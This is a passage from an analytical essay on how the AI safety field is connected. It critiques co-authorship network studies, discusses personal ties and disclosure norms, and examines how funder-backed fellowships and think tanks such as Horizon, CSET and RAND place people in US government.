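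However, the 17% of ties that run between fields are inconsistent with a strict definition of the labels. A joint paper counts towards the scores of everyone who wrote it, so a person whose papers are all pure safety cannot have written one with a person whose papers are all pure ethics. Under the strict definition, the within-field share would therefore be 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have used a looser cutoff for the network, or ties from papers outside the 6,442, but they do not explain which. Their 2026 version links to their code and data, so a reader could check.

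A looser cutoff would not remove the problem, because writing a paper together still makes two people more likely to get the same label. For example, two authors might have three papers each, one of which they wrote together. If a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author gets the majority label, the two will have the same label 62.5% of the time, regardless of their interests. If they share two of their three papers, the figure is 75%.

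Roytburg and Miller compared their result with two null models, one that shuffled the authors' labels and one that rewired the ties while keeping each author's number of ties. The real share was far higher than in either model (p < 0.01). But both models break the link between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so they put the chance level too low. A fairer model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels. The divide would probably survive this, since 83.1% is far above 50.5%, but it would be smaller.

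Even a correct null model would not show whether the divide between safety and ethics is unusual, because people mostly write papers with others who work on the same subject. Running the same calculation on other pairs of neighbouring subjects, such as machine translation and speech recognition, would show whether safety and ethics are further apart than most.

### The busiest authors

Roytburg and Miller also examined who connects the two fields by finding the shortest path between each safety author and each ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most ties, roughly 230 people, are on 88.1% of these paths. The abstract attributes a similar figure to "5% of papers", but the table behind it lists authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small number of brokers.

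The null models weaken this conclusion. The table shows the share of paths that pass through the top 5% in the real network and in both random versions, before and after removing the authors with the most ties:

| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
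| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling makes the "safety" and "ethics" labels arbitrary, yet the busiest authors are still on 86.4% of the paths. These authors connect people throughout the network, including across the two fields. Newman found similar concentration in physics, where on average 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to other people ran through a single collaborator.

In Roytburg and Miller's figures, removing 200 authors lowers the share by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. The drop is smallest in the real network, so the figures don't support their statement that it "far outpaces the decay in our null models".

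They also report that the share of paths through the top 1% falls from 58.0% to 0.0% once the 100 busiest authors are removed. Some paths between the fields must remain, because the top 5% are still on 81.8% of them. The zero presumably means that the 46 or so people in the top 1% were among those removed. Both null models also fall to 0.0%.

A different removal test supports their argument better. Removing the 400 busiest authors, about 9% of the network, raises the within-field share from 83.1% to 90.7%, so busy authors account for more than their share of the ties between fields. Part of this effect may again come from the labels, because one joint paper has less effect on the label of an author with twenty papers.

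Results are also weaker for a second network, in which two papers have a tie if they share an author. There 71.2% of ties are within a field, against about 52% expected by chance, so ties between the fields are about 60% as common as expected by chance. The illustration at the front of the paper shows ethics in blue and safety in red, with a few mixed papers in purple scattered across the wide gap between them. It appears to show this paper network, but its caption gives the 83.1% from the author network. It includes only the 1,000 papers with the most ties, though the blogger bradleclerc wrote in *Closing the Gap* that it "kind of tells you the whole story just by looking at it".

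### How far apart the authors are

The last test measures distance. Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of author pairs that a chain of joint papers connects within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise the 16.9% because a network with random labels would give 21.5%. But at five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics. The 21.5% is also a doubtful benchmark, because same-field pairs average only 19.3%. Single-field authors therefore seem to be less connected than mixed ones, whatever their subject. The average across all pairs of single-field authors is about 18.6%, so cross-field pairs fall short of it by less than two points. By seven steps, the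 gap between same-field and cross-field pairs has shrunk to one point and is no longer statistically significant.

A weighted version, in which two people are closer the more papers they have written together, gives a similar result. Paths between the fields are longer, but Roytburg and Miller describe the average lengths as "superficially similar".

The safety column is more relevant than the gap to critics' view of AI safety as one tight network. Fewer than half of the pairs of safety authors are within seven steps. In Newman's physics data, chains of joint papers linked about 85% of authors, and the average distance between two linked authors was 5.9 steps. The comparison is rough because Roytburg and Miller's filter removes papers on other subjects that might provide shorter routes.

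### What conference papers leave out

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, papers posted online without peer review. They argued that preprints may not represent the field well, that many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and that searching them all is impractical without following the network itself. These are sound reasons for a study of academic computer science, but leaving out preprints excludes much of what the critics mean by AI safety.

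Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, and that researchers often discuss the newest work in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. AI ethics has two dedicated conferences, which supplied 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers. To build a comparable safety collection, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched the publications of some individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research and Transluce. These searches provided 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers. The collection still leaves out blog posts.

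The conference data therefore probably include many academics who work on model robustness and have no link to Coefficient Giving or effective altruism. They probably also include too few people from the organisations that critics name. Adding the missing papers would probably raise the share of co-authorship ties within safety, since a paper written inside one company or nonprofit is unlikely to have an ethics researcher among its authors.

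Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers are about rather than who wrote them together. They found that ethics papers concentrate on injustice and present harms and safety papers on anticipating risks from more capable systems, but that both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This overlap is compatible with a divide in co-authorship, because two groups can study the same problems without writing together.

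### Two hundred hand-picked papers

The Columbia students chose a much smaller collection by hand, aiming for the papers that people in AI safety treat as essential. They started with landmark papers, added others by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and by searching for prominent researchers, and checked the result against four reading lists. *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

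Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group, in which academic and company authors form separate clusters. A small number of people with more than one affiliation connect the clusters, and most of them moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students call the field a "trading zone" in which institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence.

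We should expect one large connected group in a co-authorship network, as with company boards. Newman found that the largest connected group usually contains 80 to 90% of a field's authors, and 93% in biomedicine. Choosing papers by searching for prominent researchers also makes a large group more likely, because the papers added will mostly share an author with those already chosen.

The students report that people with several affiliations are under 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a quarter of the 1,815 authors is 454 people and 60% of them is 272, while 10% of all authors is only 181. For both percentages to hold, the group above the cutoff could contain at most about 300 people.

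This is probably because most authors have a betweenness of exactly zero. A paper's co-authors are all tied to each other, so no shortest path runs through someone who wrote only that paper. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and anyone who links two papers counts as above it.

This makes the result partly automatic. An author normally needs at least two papers in the collection to have a betweenness above zero, and more papers also mean more chances to list several affiliations. Prolific authors will therefore tend to have both a betweenness above zero and several affiliations, even if changing jobs does not affect their position in the network. Comparing authors with the same number of papers would show whether the affiliations matter.

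### Laboratories at the edge

Among institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities have the highest eigenvector centrality. The companies write more of their papers in-house, and a paper with only Anthropic authors creates no tie to any other institution. A map of joint papers therefore places Anthropic and OpenAI closer to the edge than most maps of AI safety, which put them at the centre because they draw money and jobs.

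The ranking also depends on how authors report where they work. One commenter on the post objected that 200 papers is a small sample and asked whether it included papers from fellowship programmes such as MATS, which alone had contributed to about 185. These programmes draw mentors from other institutions, which might explain why universities look so central. The commenter estimated that adding the papers these programmes list would bring the collection to 400 to 500.

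The students accepted much of this. They agreed that fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, which gives a university credit for work done elsewhere. They planned to look for a way to record fellowship ties and to test a larger collection, but worried that choosing papers by keyword would distort the picture of a field spread over several disciplines. When another commenter suggested using citations, the students replied that a joint paper is easier to interpret, since a citation can be praise or criticism.

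The omission matters especially for the critics' claim. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, provides most of MATS's money, so a collection with few MATS papers leaves out some of the work most closely tied to that funder.

The students promised a follow-up post with revised charts. The project's next public appearance seems to be *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting. It describes the same kind of hand-picked collection, alongside studies of safety experiments and job advertisements, and again concludes that people with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and commercial worlds. It gives no new figures.

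### How much a joint paper should count

To stop papers with many authors from dominating the network, the students gave each of their ties less weight. They set the weight at 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors, and credit the formula to Newman. The formula in Newman's paper is 1/(n − 1). He imagined scientists dividing their time equally among their co-authors, so that each author's ties from one paper always add up to 1. With the square root, they add up to more as the paper gets longer:

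| Authors on the paper | Ties created | Weight per tie, Newman | Weight per tie, students | Total per author, Newman | Total per author, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 9.95 |

Under Newman's formula, two people must write nine ten-author papers together to have as strong a tie as they would get from one two-author paper. Under the students' formula, three are enough. Large papers, which are common at AI companies, therefore count for more in the students' network than Newman intended. The choice of formula cannot affect the 95% figure, because weights do not change who is connected to whom, but it could affect any score that uses tie strength.

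The students used another formula for ties between institutions, ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. Five authors from each of two institutions give a weight of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. Roytburg and Miller weighted ties by the number of joint papers and did not adjust for the number of authors.

### A divided field and a connected one

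The two studies can be compared on one scale. Assortativity measures how far ties favour nodes of the same type:

assortativity = (share of ties within a type − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

The assortativity coefficient is 1 if every tie joins two nodes of the same type and 0 if type makes no difference. The students report 0.087 for their network of institutions, where the types are probably universities, companies, nonprofits and government bodies. In Roytburg and Miller's study, 83.1% of ties join nodes of the same type, compared with 50.6% expected by chance, which gives a coefficient of 0.66.

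These figures are compatible because safety researchers can write mainly with other safety researchers and still collaborate across universities and companies. The students could not have found a gap between safety and ethics because they included only safety papers. Roytburg and Miller did not record where authors worked, so they could not have found the ties between sectors.

A co-authorship network can also be sharply divided even when almost everyone in it is connected, because a single paper can join two large clusters. How connected the network looks depends on which papers are included. Two hundred well-known papers with prominent authors give a compact network, but in one built from thousands of conference papers, most pairs of safety authors are more than seven steps apart or have no path between them.

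Neither study measured what anyone believes, but Newman suggested one way co-authorship might bear on that question. He noticed that the shortest path between two network researchers ran partly through papers on other subjects. He thought this was a good sign, because people from different scientific camps are more likely to hold independent opinions. Testing this in AI safety would require each author's papers on every subject, which neither collection includes.

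## Marriages, shared houses and shared offices: ties that public records miss

Co-authorship is public because the names appear on the paper. Couples, housemates and people who share an office usually leave no such record, and many critics of AI safety think these ties matter more than joint papers. A few personal ties are public, mostly because the people or organisations involved disclosed them. Adding even one can change a network map a great deal, but how much depends on which other ties the analyst has missed.

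### Who counts as a member

Before searching for hidden ties, an analyst has to decide whose ties to search for. Sociologists call this the boundary specification problem, after a chapter first published in 1983. Laumann, Marsden and Prensky (1989) argued in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* that network data are valid only if the boundary fits the social system under study.

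Analysts can accept the participants' own sense of who belongs to a network (the "realist" approach) or impose a rule (the "nominalist" approach). *On Network Theory* traces some of the confusion about what a network is to these two views. The rules are usually based on position, event or relation, and *Social Network Analysis: An Introduction* (Marin and Wellman, 2009) illustrates them with researchers who study heart disease. A position rule might include everyone who works in a hospital cardiology department. An event rule might include anyone who attended at least two cardiology conferences in the past three years. A relation rule might start with people who published in one key journal, then add their co-authors and their co-authors' co-authors.

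The same approaches give very different versions of AI safety:

| Rule | Applied to AI safety | Who enters | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sense of belonging | People who say they are part of it | Ben Mann of Anthropic, who wrote in 2019 that he identified as an effective altruist | People who do the same work but avoid the label |
| Position | Staff, directors and trustees of listed organisations | Ben Bernanke, as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Donors without a post; independent writers such as Zvi Mowshowitz |
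| Relation | Anyone within reach of a starting point through one kind of tie | Amazon and Google, if the analyst starts at Anthropic and follows shareholdings | Anyone with no tie to the starting point |
| Event | People who attended a conference or signed a pledge | Nearly 30 Anthropic employees who registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026 | People who share the concern but stayed at home |

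The relation rule is the most misleading one for testing critics' main claim, that AI safety is one connected network. If an analyst finds people only by following ties outward from Anthropic, everyone on the map will have a path to Anthropic whether or not the claim is true. Journalists often work this way because they find the next name to look up in each biography they read.

The event rule may instead count people who don't share the movement's views. Transformer reported that Anthropic had more than twice as many people registered for that conference as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. But three of Anthropic's registrants were recruiters, who may have gone to hire people.

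How people describe themselves depends on which label they are asked about. Dario Amodei would surely say that he works on AI safety, but he has distanced himself from effective altruism. People's answers can also change when a label becomes unpopular, even if their jobs, friends and opinions stay the same.

Marin and Wellman point out that analysts often combine rules. Requiring both a post at a listed organisation and attendance at the conference would probably remove Bernanke, but it would keep the recruiters.

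Leaving one person out of a network can substantially lower the average number of ties measured. Kossinets (2006), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, gives an example with seven people who have 3.1 ties each on average. Removing one person who has four ties lowers the average among the other six to 2.3, about a quarter less.

### The personal ties on record

The best-documented personal tie in AI safety is the marriage of Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, and Holden Karnofsky. Since Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the marriage has mattered more to how the company governs itself than to who funds the field. According to Transformer, he led the development of the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy announced in February 2026. The policy sets out how Anthropic manages the risks of its models and recommends that companies have independent bodies review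 their safety claims, so Karnofsky shaped the rules for outside review of a company his wife chairs.

Public records rarely show marriages. Anthropic's prospectus is an exception because it reflects one in a note on Karnofsky's stock options, but the prospectus exists only because the company was listing its shares.

The house that Paul Christiano shared with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei is on record because Open Philanthropy disclosed it in 2017, six years before Anthropic made Christiano a trustee. It is good evidence that Christiano and Amodei knew each other well in 2017, but much weaker evidence about their relationship in 2023, and it does not show how Christiano acted as a trustee. Still, anyone assessing how independent the first trustees were could reasonably ask about it.

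METR shares an office, Constellation, with employees of AI companies. Built In's *Constellation Institute* describes it as a research centre in Berkeley that brings together people from nonprofits, universities, industry and government. Constellation's published staff biographies show that its interim chief executive used to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, but they don't show who eats lunch with whom, which matters more for METR's independence.

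Like a large funder, a shared office is better drawn as its own node than as ties between everyone who works there. It gives people an opportunity for contact, so METR's staff may hear about problems at a company sooner, or they may hesitate to criticise people they see every day.

Anthropic's Karnofsky also wrote on LessWrong that many of the company's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", as Transformer reported. He added that they could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review Anthropic. METR refuses their donations, but other potential reviewers may not.

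### What one hidden tie changes

Suppose two groups of five people each work closely together, so everyone has a tie to everyone else in their own group, but no recorded tie joins the groups. An analyst then learns that Ann, in one group, is married to Ben, in the other. Adding the marriage to the network creates a path between each of the five people in Ann's group and each of the five in Ben's, connecting 25 pairs. Ann is on the only shortest path between each of her four colleagues and all five people in Ben's group, so her betweenness rises from 0 to 4 × 5 = 20. Ben's rises by the same amount.

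If the analyst later discovers that another member of Ann's group shares a house with another member of Ben's, the figures change again:

| | No tie between the groups | The marriage | The marriage and the shared house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a path (out of 45) | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Density | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Transitivity | 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Ann's betweenness | 0 | 20 | 8 |

Density barely changes, even though one tie has joined two separate groups. Ann's betweenness changes the most and is also the least reliable figure. The second tie reduces it by more than half, because many people can now reach the other group without going through her. An analyst who finds a famous couple but misses an ordinary friendship will therefore overstate the couple's importance as brokers.

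An unrecorded tie adds less to a network map when a recorded one already links the same organisations. For a time, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic were linked by both Karnofsky's marriage and Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board. A map with only the board seat would still have shown the link, but not how close it was or how long it was likely to last.

### Which measures survive missing data

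Data on real networks have many gaps. To see which measures stay accurate despite them, Kossinets took a real network of 16,726 physicists and their 22,016 papers, treated it as complete, deleted part of it at random and compared the results with the original. He counted an error as tolerable if it stayed within 10%.

He deleted papers to represent social settings that a researcher had overlooked, such as clubs or offices. He also deleted authors to represent people outside the boundary. Finally, he simulated a survey in which some authors did not answer, though their colleagues could still name them. The table shows how much data could be missing before the error exceeded 10%, and the direction of the error:

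| Measure | Papers missing | Authors missing | Authors not answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of ties | 14%, too low | 10%, too low | 30%, too low |
| Clustering | 25%, too high | At least 50% | 35%, too low |
| Size of the largest connected group | 15%, too low | 8%, too low | About 30% |
| Average distance within that group | 40%, too high | 30%, too high | 50%, too high |

If one person doesn't report a tie, the other still can. METR, for example, discloses social ties to AI companies, so readers can learn about them even if the companies publish nothing.

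The result for clustering may be surprising. Missing settings make a network look more clustered than it really is. People who belong to two settings join them together, so if the analyst overlooks one, the other remains as a tight clique with fewer open triples around it. Kossinets adds missing settings to Newman and colleagues' formula for random networks:

clustering = 1 ÷ [1 + μ(1 − θ)]

Here μ is the average number of settings per person and θ is the share of settings that are missing. When people average 3.5 settings, clustering is 0.22 with complete data and 0.36 with half of the settings missing.

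If this holds for AI safety, a map that uses only board seats and joint papers will understate how many people are linked, directly or through others, and overstate how cliquish they are. Critics would then be right that hidden ties make the field more connected than it looks, but including those ties would also make it look less like a closed circle.

In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006), Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt tested centrality scores by adding and deleting nodes and ties at random in simulated networks of different sizes and densities. Accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as errors increased, and the different centrality measures responded in much the same way. Errors did less harm in dense networks, except for missing ties, which did less harm in sparse ones.

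*Analyzing the resilience of board interlock networks under imperfect data*, a master's thesis by Lucchese (2016), found a different result for real company boards. It subjected six European networks to 15 kinds of error, including some concentrated on companies with many ties or high revenue. Degree was far more resistant to bad data than betweenness, and the division of companies into communities hardly changed. The Ann and Ben example suggests that betweenness is fragile because it depends on whether alternative routes exist, and a single missing tie can hide one. A map of AI safety that ranks people as "brokers" by betweenness therefore deserves more suspicion than one that counts their ties.

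Most of this research assumes that data go missing at random, which Kossinets calls a big simplification. In *Structural Effects of Network Sampling Coverage I*, Smith and Moody removed nodes at random from 12 real networks and found that errors generally grew with the amount of missing data. In AI safety the gaps are unlikely to be random. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) notes that some people are more willing than others to reveal their relationships. Someone whose partner works at the company they evaluate has more reason to keep quiet than someone whose partner works in an unrelated field, so the missing ties may be the ones that matter most. Simulations that remove data at random probably understate the resulting errors, and nobody has measured by how much.

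### Looking at a culture instead of its members

Another approach is to study what a community reads, discusses and rewards instead of listing who knows whom. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) does this for what it calls the AI safety epistemic community, a group of people who share ways of producing and judging knowledge. It traces how effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) and AI safety brought several communities together. It also examines four channels that develop and spread these ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

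These channels can give people who have never met a shared outlook. Two students on different continents might follow the same career advice, read the same forum and enter the same competition. They might agree with each other more than two colleagues at Constellation do, but a map of personal ties would show no line between them. A network analyst could record each forum or competition as an event, but would still miss everyone who reads a forum without posting.

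In the abstract of a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed argues that members of the AI safety community have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their views in debates about AI. This comes closer to supporting the critics' claim about a shared outlook than a list of marriages could. However, Ahmed and colleagues described one community in detail and did not explore parallel communities in depth. Their study can explain how AI safety maintains its common ideas, but it cannot show whether the field is more uniform than AI ethics, academic economics or any other field with its own journals and prizes.

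At least some people who depend on the network for funding also criticise its culture. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which suggests that researchers who worry about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths by building their own intellectual ecosystem.

### Disclosure, privacy and one-sided searches

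The argument for disclosing personal ties is strongest when one person has power over the other's organisation, for example by assessing its models, awarding it money or electing its directors. Readers can't judge the independence of an assessment if they don't know that its author is married to someone at the company. The argument is much weaker for a junior researcher who is dating a junior engineer elsewhere. Disclosure also affects both partners, and only one of them may have agreed to a public role.

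Organisations have different rules on which personal relationships must be disclosed and to whom. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. The reporter may write about its competitors, but the article must disclose the conflict. The rule covers romantic and financial relationships but not friendships. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety research programmes, gives managers 48 hours to report a romantic relationship with someone in their reporting line. All employees must report romantic or sexual relationships that could create a conflict, but to designated contacts rather than the public.

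Friendship is the hardest case. METR states that some staff have strong social ties to AI companies, which goes further than Transformer's rule but is too general to help with any particular report. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research hopes that AI evaluation will follow the example of larger, well-established industries. If the model is financial auditing, close friendships would count as conflicts of interest, because American regulators have penalised an accounting firm over one.

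A reasonable compromise would be for evaluators to collect the details privately and publish one sentence with each assessment, stating that nobody who worked on it is married to, dating or living with an employee of the company. If an evaluator couldn't truthfully publish that sentence, it could move the person to another project or disclose the type of relationship. Disclosing even the type could identify someone at an organisation with only a few dozen staff, so moving the person would usually be better.

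The search for personal ties can also be biased. Suppose two rival communities each have 20 personal ties. Reporters who distrust one of them search its members' wedding announcements and old blog posts and find 10 of the ties. Nobody looks closely at the other community, and only one of its ties is found. The first now appears to have ten times as many ties as the second, although they have the same number.

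Biologists have the same problem when they study animal networks. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* warns that observers may record brightly coloured or active individuals more often, and that this bias may matter more than missing some individuals. In simulations of ecological networks, *Revealing biases in the sampling of ecological interaction networks* found that sampling one module (a cluster of closely linked species) at a time could leave whole modules hidden. A reporter who investigates only Anthropic's circle samples in much the same way.

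Organisations that disclose personal ties look more connected on a network map than equally connected ones that publish nothing. Much of what critics know about the shared house comes from Open Philanthropy's own grant page, and much of what they know about METR's office comes from METR. Analysts comparing two communities should therefore ask both the same questions and spend the same effort on each. Where they can't, they should leave personal ties out of the comparison and use them only to judge whether a particular person should have made a particular decision.

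## Think tanks and fellowships that place people in government

Fellowships are easier to trace than personal ties because the organisations that run them usually publish their placements. Politico relied partly on such records for its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms, and that the rules favoured by the fellows' backers would protect the largest AI companies.

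People in a network have access if they work in a government office or can get a meeting there. They give advice if they recommend a policy or draft one. They have an effect only if the government does something it would not otherwise have done. The public record shows a lot of access and some substantial advice, but it contains almost no evidence about effect.

### Who controls a fellow's work

Politico's main example was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with expertise in AI and biotechnology in Washington. Open Philanthropy launched the fellowship in 2021, and Horizon's founders ran it as consultants until they had their own charity. Open Philanthropy's call for applicants and an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) show how it works:

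| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A foundation pays the organisers, or pays fellows and hosts directly | Foundation |
| Selection | Applicants send essays, a CV and a statement of motivation | Organisers, with outside advisers |
| Training | Eight to ten weeks, mostly part-time and remote, on how policy is made | Organisers |
| Matching | Fellows and possible hosts interview each other | Fellow and host |
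| Placement | Six months to two years of full-time work, at no cost to the host | Host |
| Renewal | A second term | Fellow and host; in the first round, Open Philanthropy too |
| Afterwards | Many fellows take permanent jobs in government or policy | Employer |

The host has the most control over fellows' work, which Horizon described as "entirely driven by their host organization" in a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The work can still matter a great deal, since Open Philanthropy told applicants that congressional fellows would help draft legislation and educate members.

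A foundation therefore has influence mostly through the choice of people. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that fellows need not share any particular worldview. Applicants can be interested in a risk without having a settled opinion about it, though they probably worry about AI more than most people. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views vary widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

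Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the organization "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". This fits Zwetsloot's statement that he ran the project independently, but it fits less well with the first round's rules, which required Open Philanthropy's agreement for a fellow to stay a second term.

### Horizon's money and its fellows

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of 15 fellows. Ten of them went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. The money went to the fellows and some of their hosts, although later press reports wrongly describe it as seed funding for Horizon. The 15 fellows had 12 hosts. An analyst who linked every pair of hosts because they took fellows from the same group would create 66 ties, including one between the Brookings Institution and the Pentagon.

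Horizon's own start-up money came from Good Ventures. As usual, the public tax return for 2022 names no donors, but the figures in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are enough to identify the main one. Horizon had revenue of $11,937,990 that year. The public support test for gifts excludes whatever a single donor gives above 2% of the total, and the return lists $11,599,230 as excluded. That is exactly what remains of Good Ventures' $11,837,990 grant after subtracting the 2% ($238,760), so Good Ventures supplied 99% of Horizon's revenue in 2022. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

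Coefficient Giving's share of Horizon's funding since then is harder to calculate. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* finds $30.1 million in grants to Horizon in filings from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave 39% of this, and another 46% came through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the two sponsors of donor-advised funds that Coefficient Giving used to pay MATS. If all of that 46% was also Coefficient Giving's money, its share would be about 86%, but other donors use the same sponsors.

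The 2022 return also lists Helen Toner as one of Horizon's three directors, working about an hour a week. She was on OpenAI's board at the time, so OpenAI and Horizon had a board interlock in the strict sense.

Horizon has grown since Politico's report. Its 2025 group of 27 fellows was its largest yet, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, the Washington Examiner reported in 2025. Other fellows have gone to the White House, the Department of Commerce and the conservative Heritage Foundation. In 2026 Horizon was recruiting again, at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to an advertisement that Rutgers carried. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for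 the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

### Politico's charge of a conflict of interest

Politico found that the three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Politico also found that two fellows attended a closed Senate forum with technology executives.

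The offices' replies suggest that the fellows' roles varied. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act and had since joined the staff. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have specific policy interests. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the idea that Open Philanthropy or its grantees were after money was "misguided".

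Part of the disagreement was over who would gain from licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare their smaller rivals. They could both be right, since a rule that applies only above a high threshold would cost today's leaders money and make it harder for smaller companies to catch up.

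The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Around the same time, researchers at groups funded by Open Philanthropy were promoting licensing. If Anthropic had been directing them, they would probably have argued against it.

Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's report in Fortune's newsletter and described the influence as covert. That describes the fellowships poorly, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. But a lawmaker may still not know who pays for a fellow in a nearby office. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure, which would address that problem while letting the host office keep its expert.

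### A professor on loan from CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is a different route into government. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. These grants made up almost all of its funding. CSET told Politico that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, moved to the White House in March 2021 and hired Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Horizon, by contrast, provides workers to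 its hosts for free.

Semafor has called Buchanan one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Examiner connects this to Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep the restrictions and whose early investors included Dustin Moskovitz. But national security hawks with no tie to Moskovitz also support the restrictions, and Anthropic's letter came years after Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, which is selection rather than influence.

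### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The strongest evidence of advice concerns RAND, a large think tank that Matheny has led since leaving the White House in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, and Matheny had discretion over how to spend both grants. RAND told Politico that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings.

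On 19 April the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the plan was unfinished. The email is much better evidence of an attempt to influence policy than a fellow's job title, because it shows what he proposed, when, and to whom.

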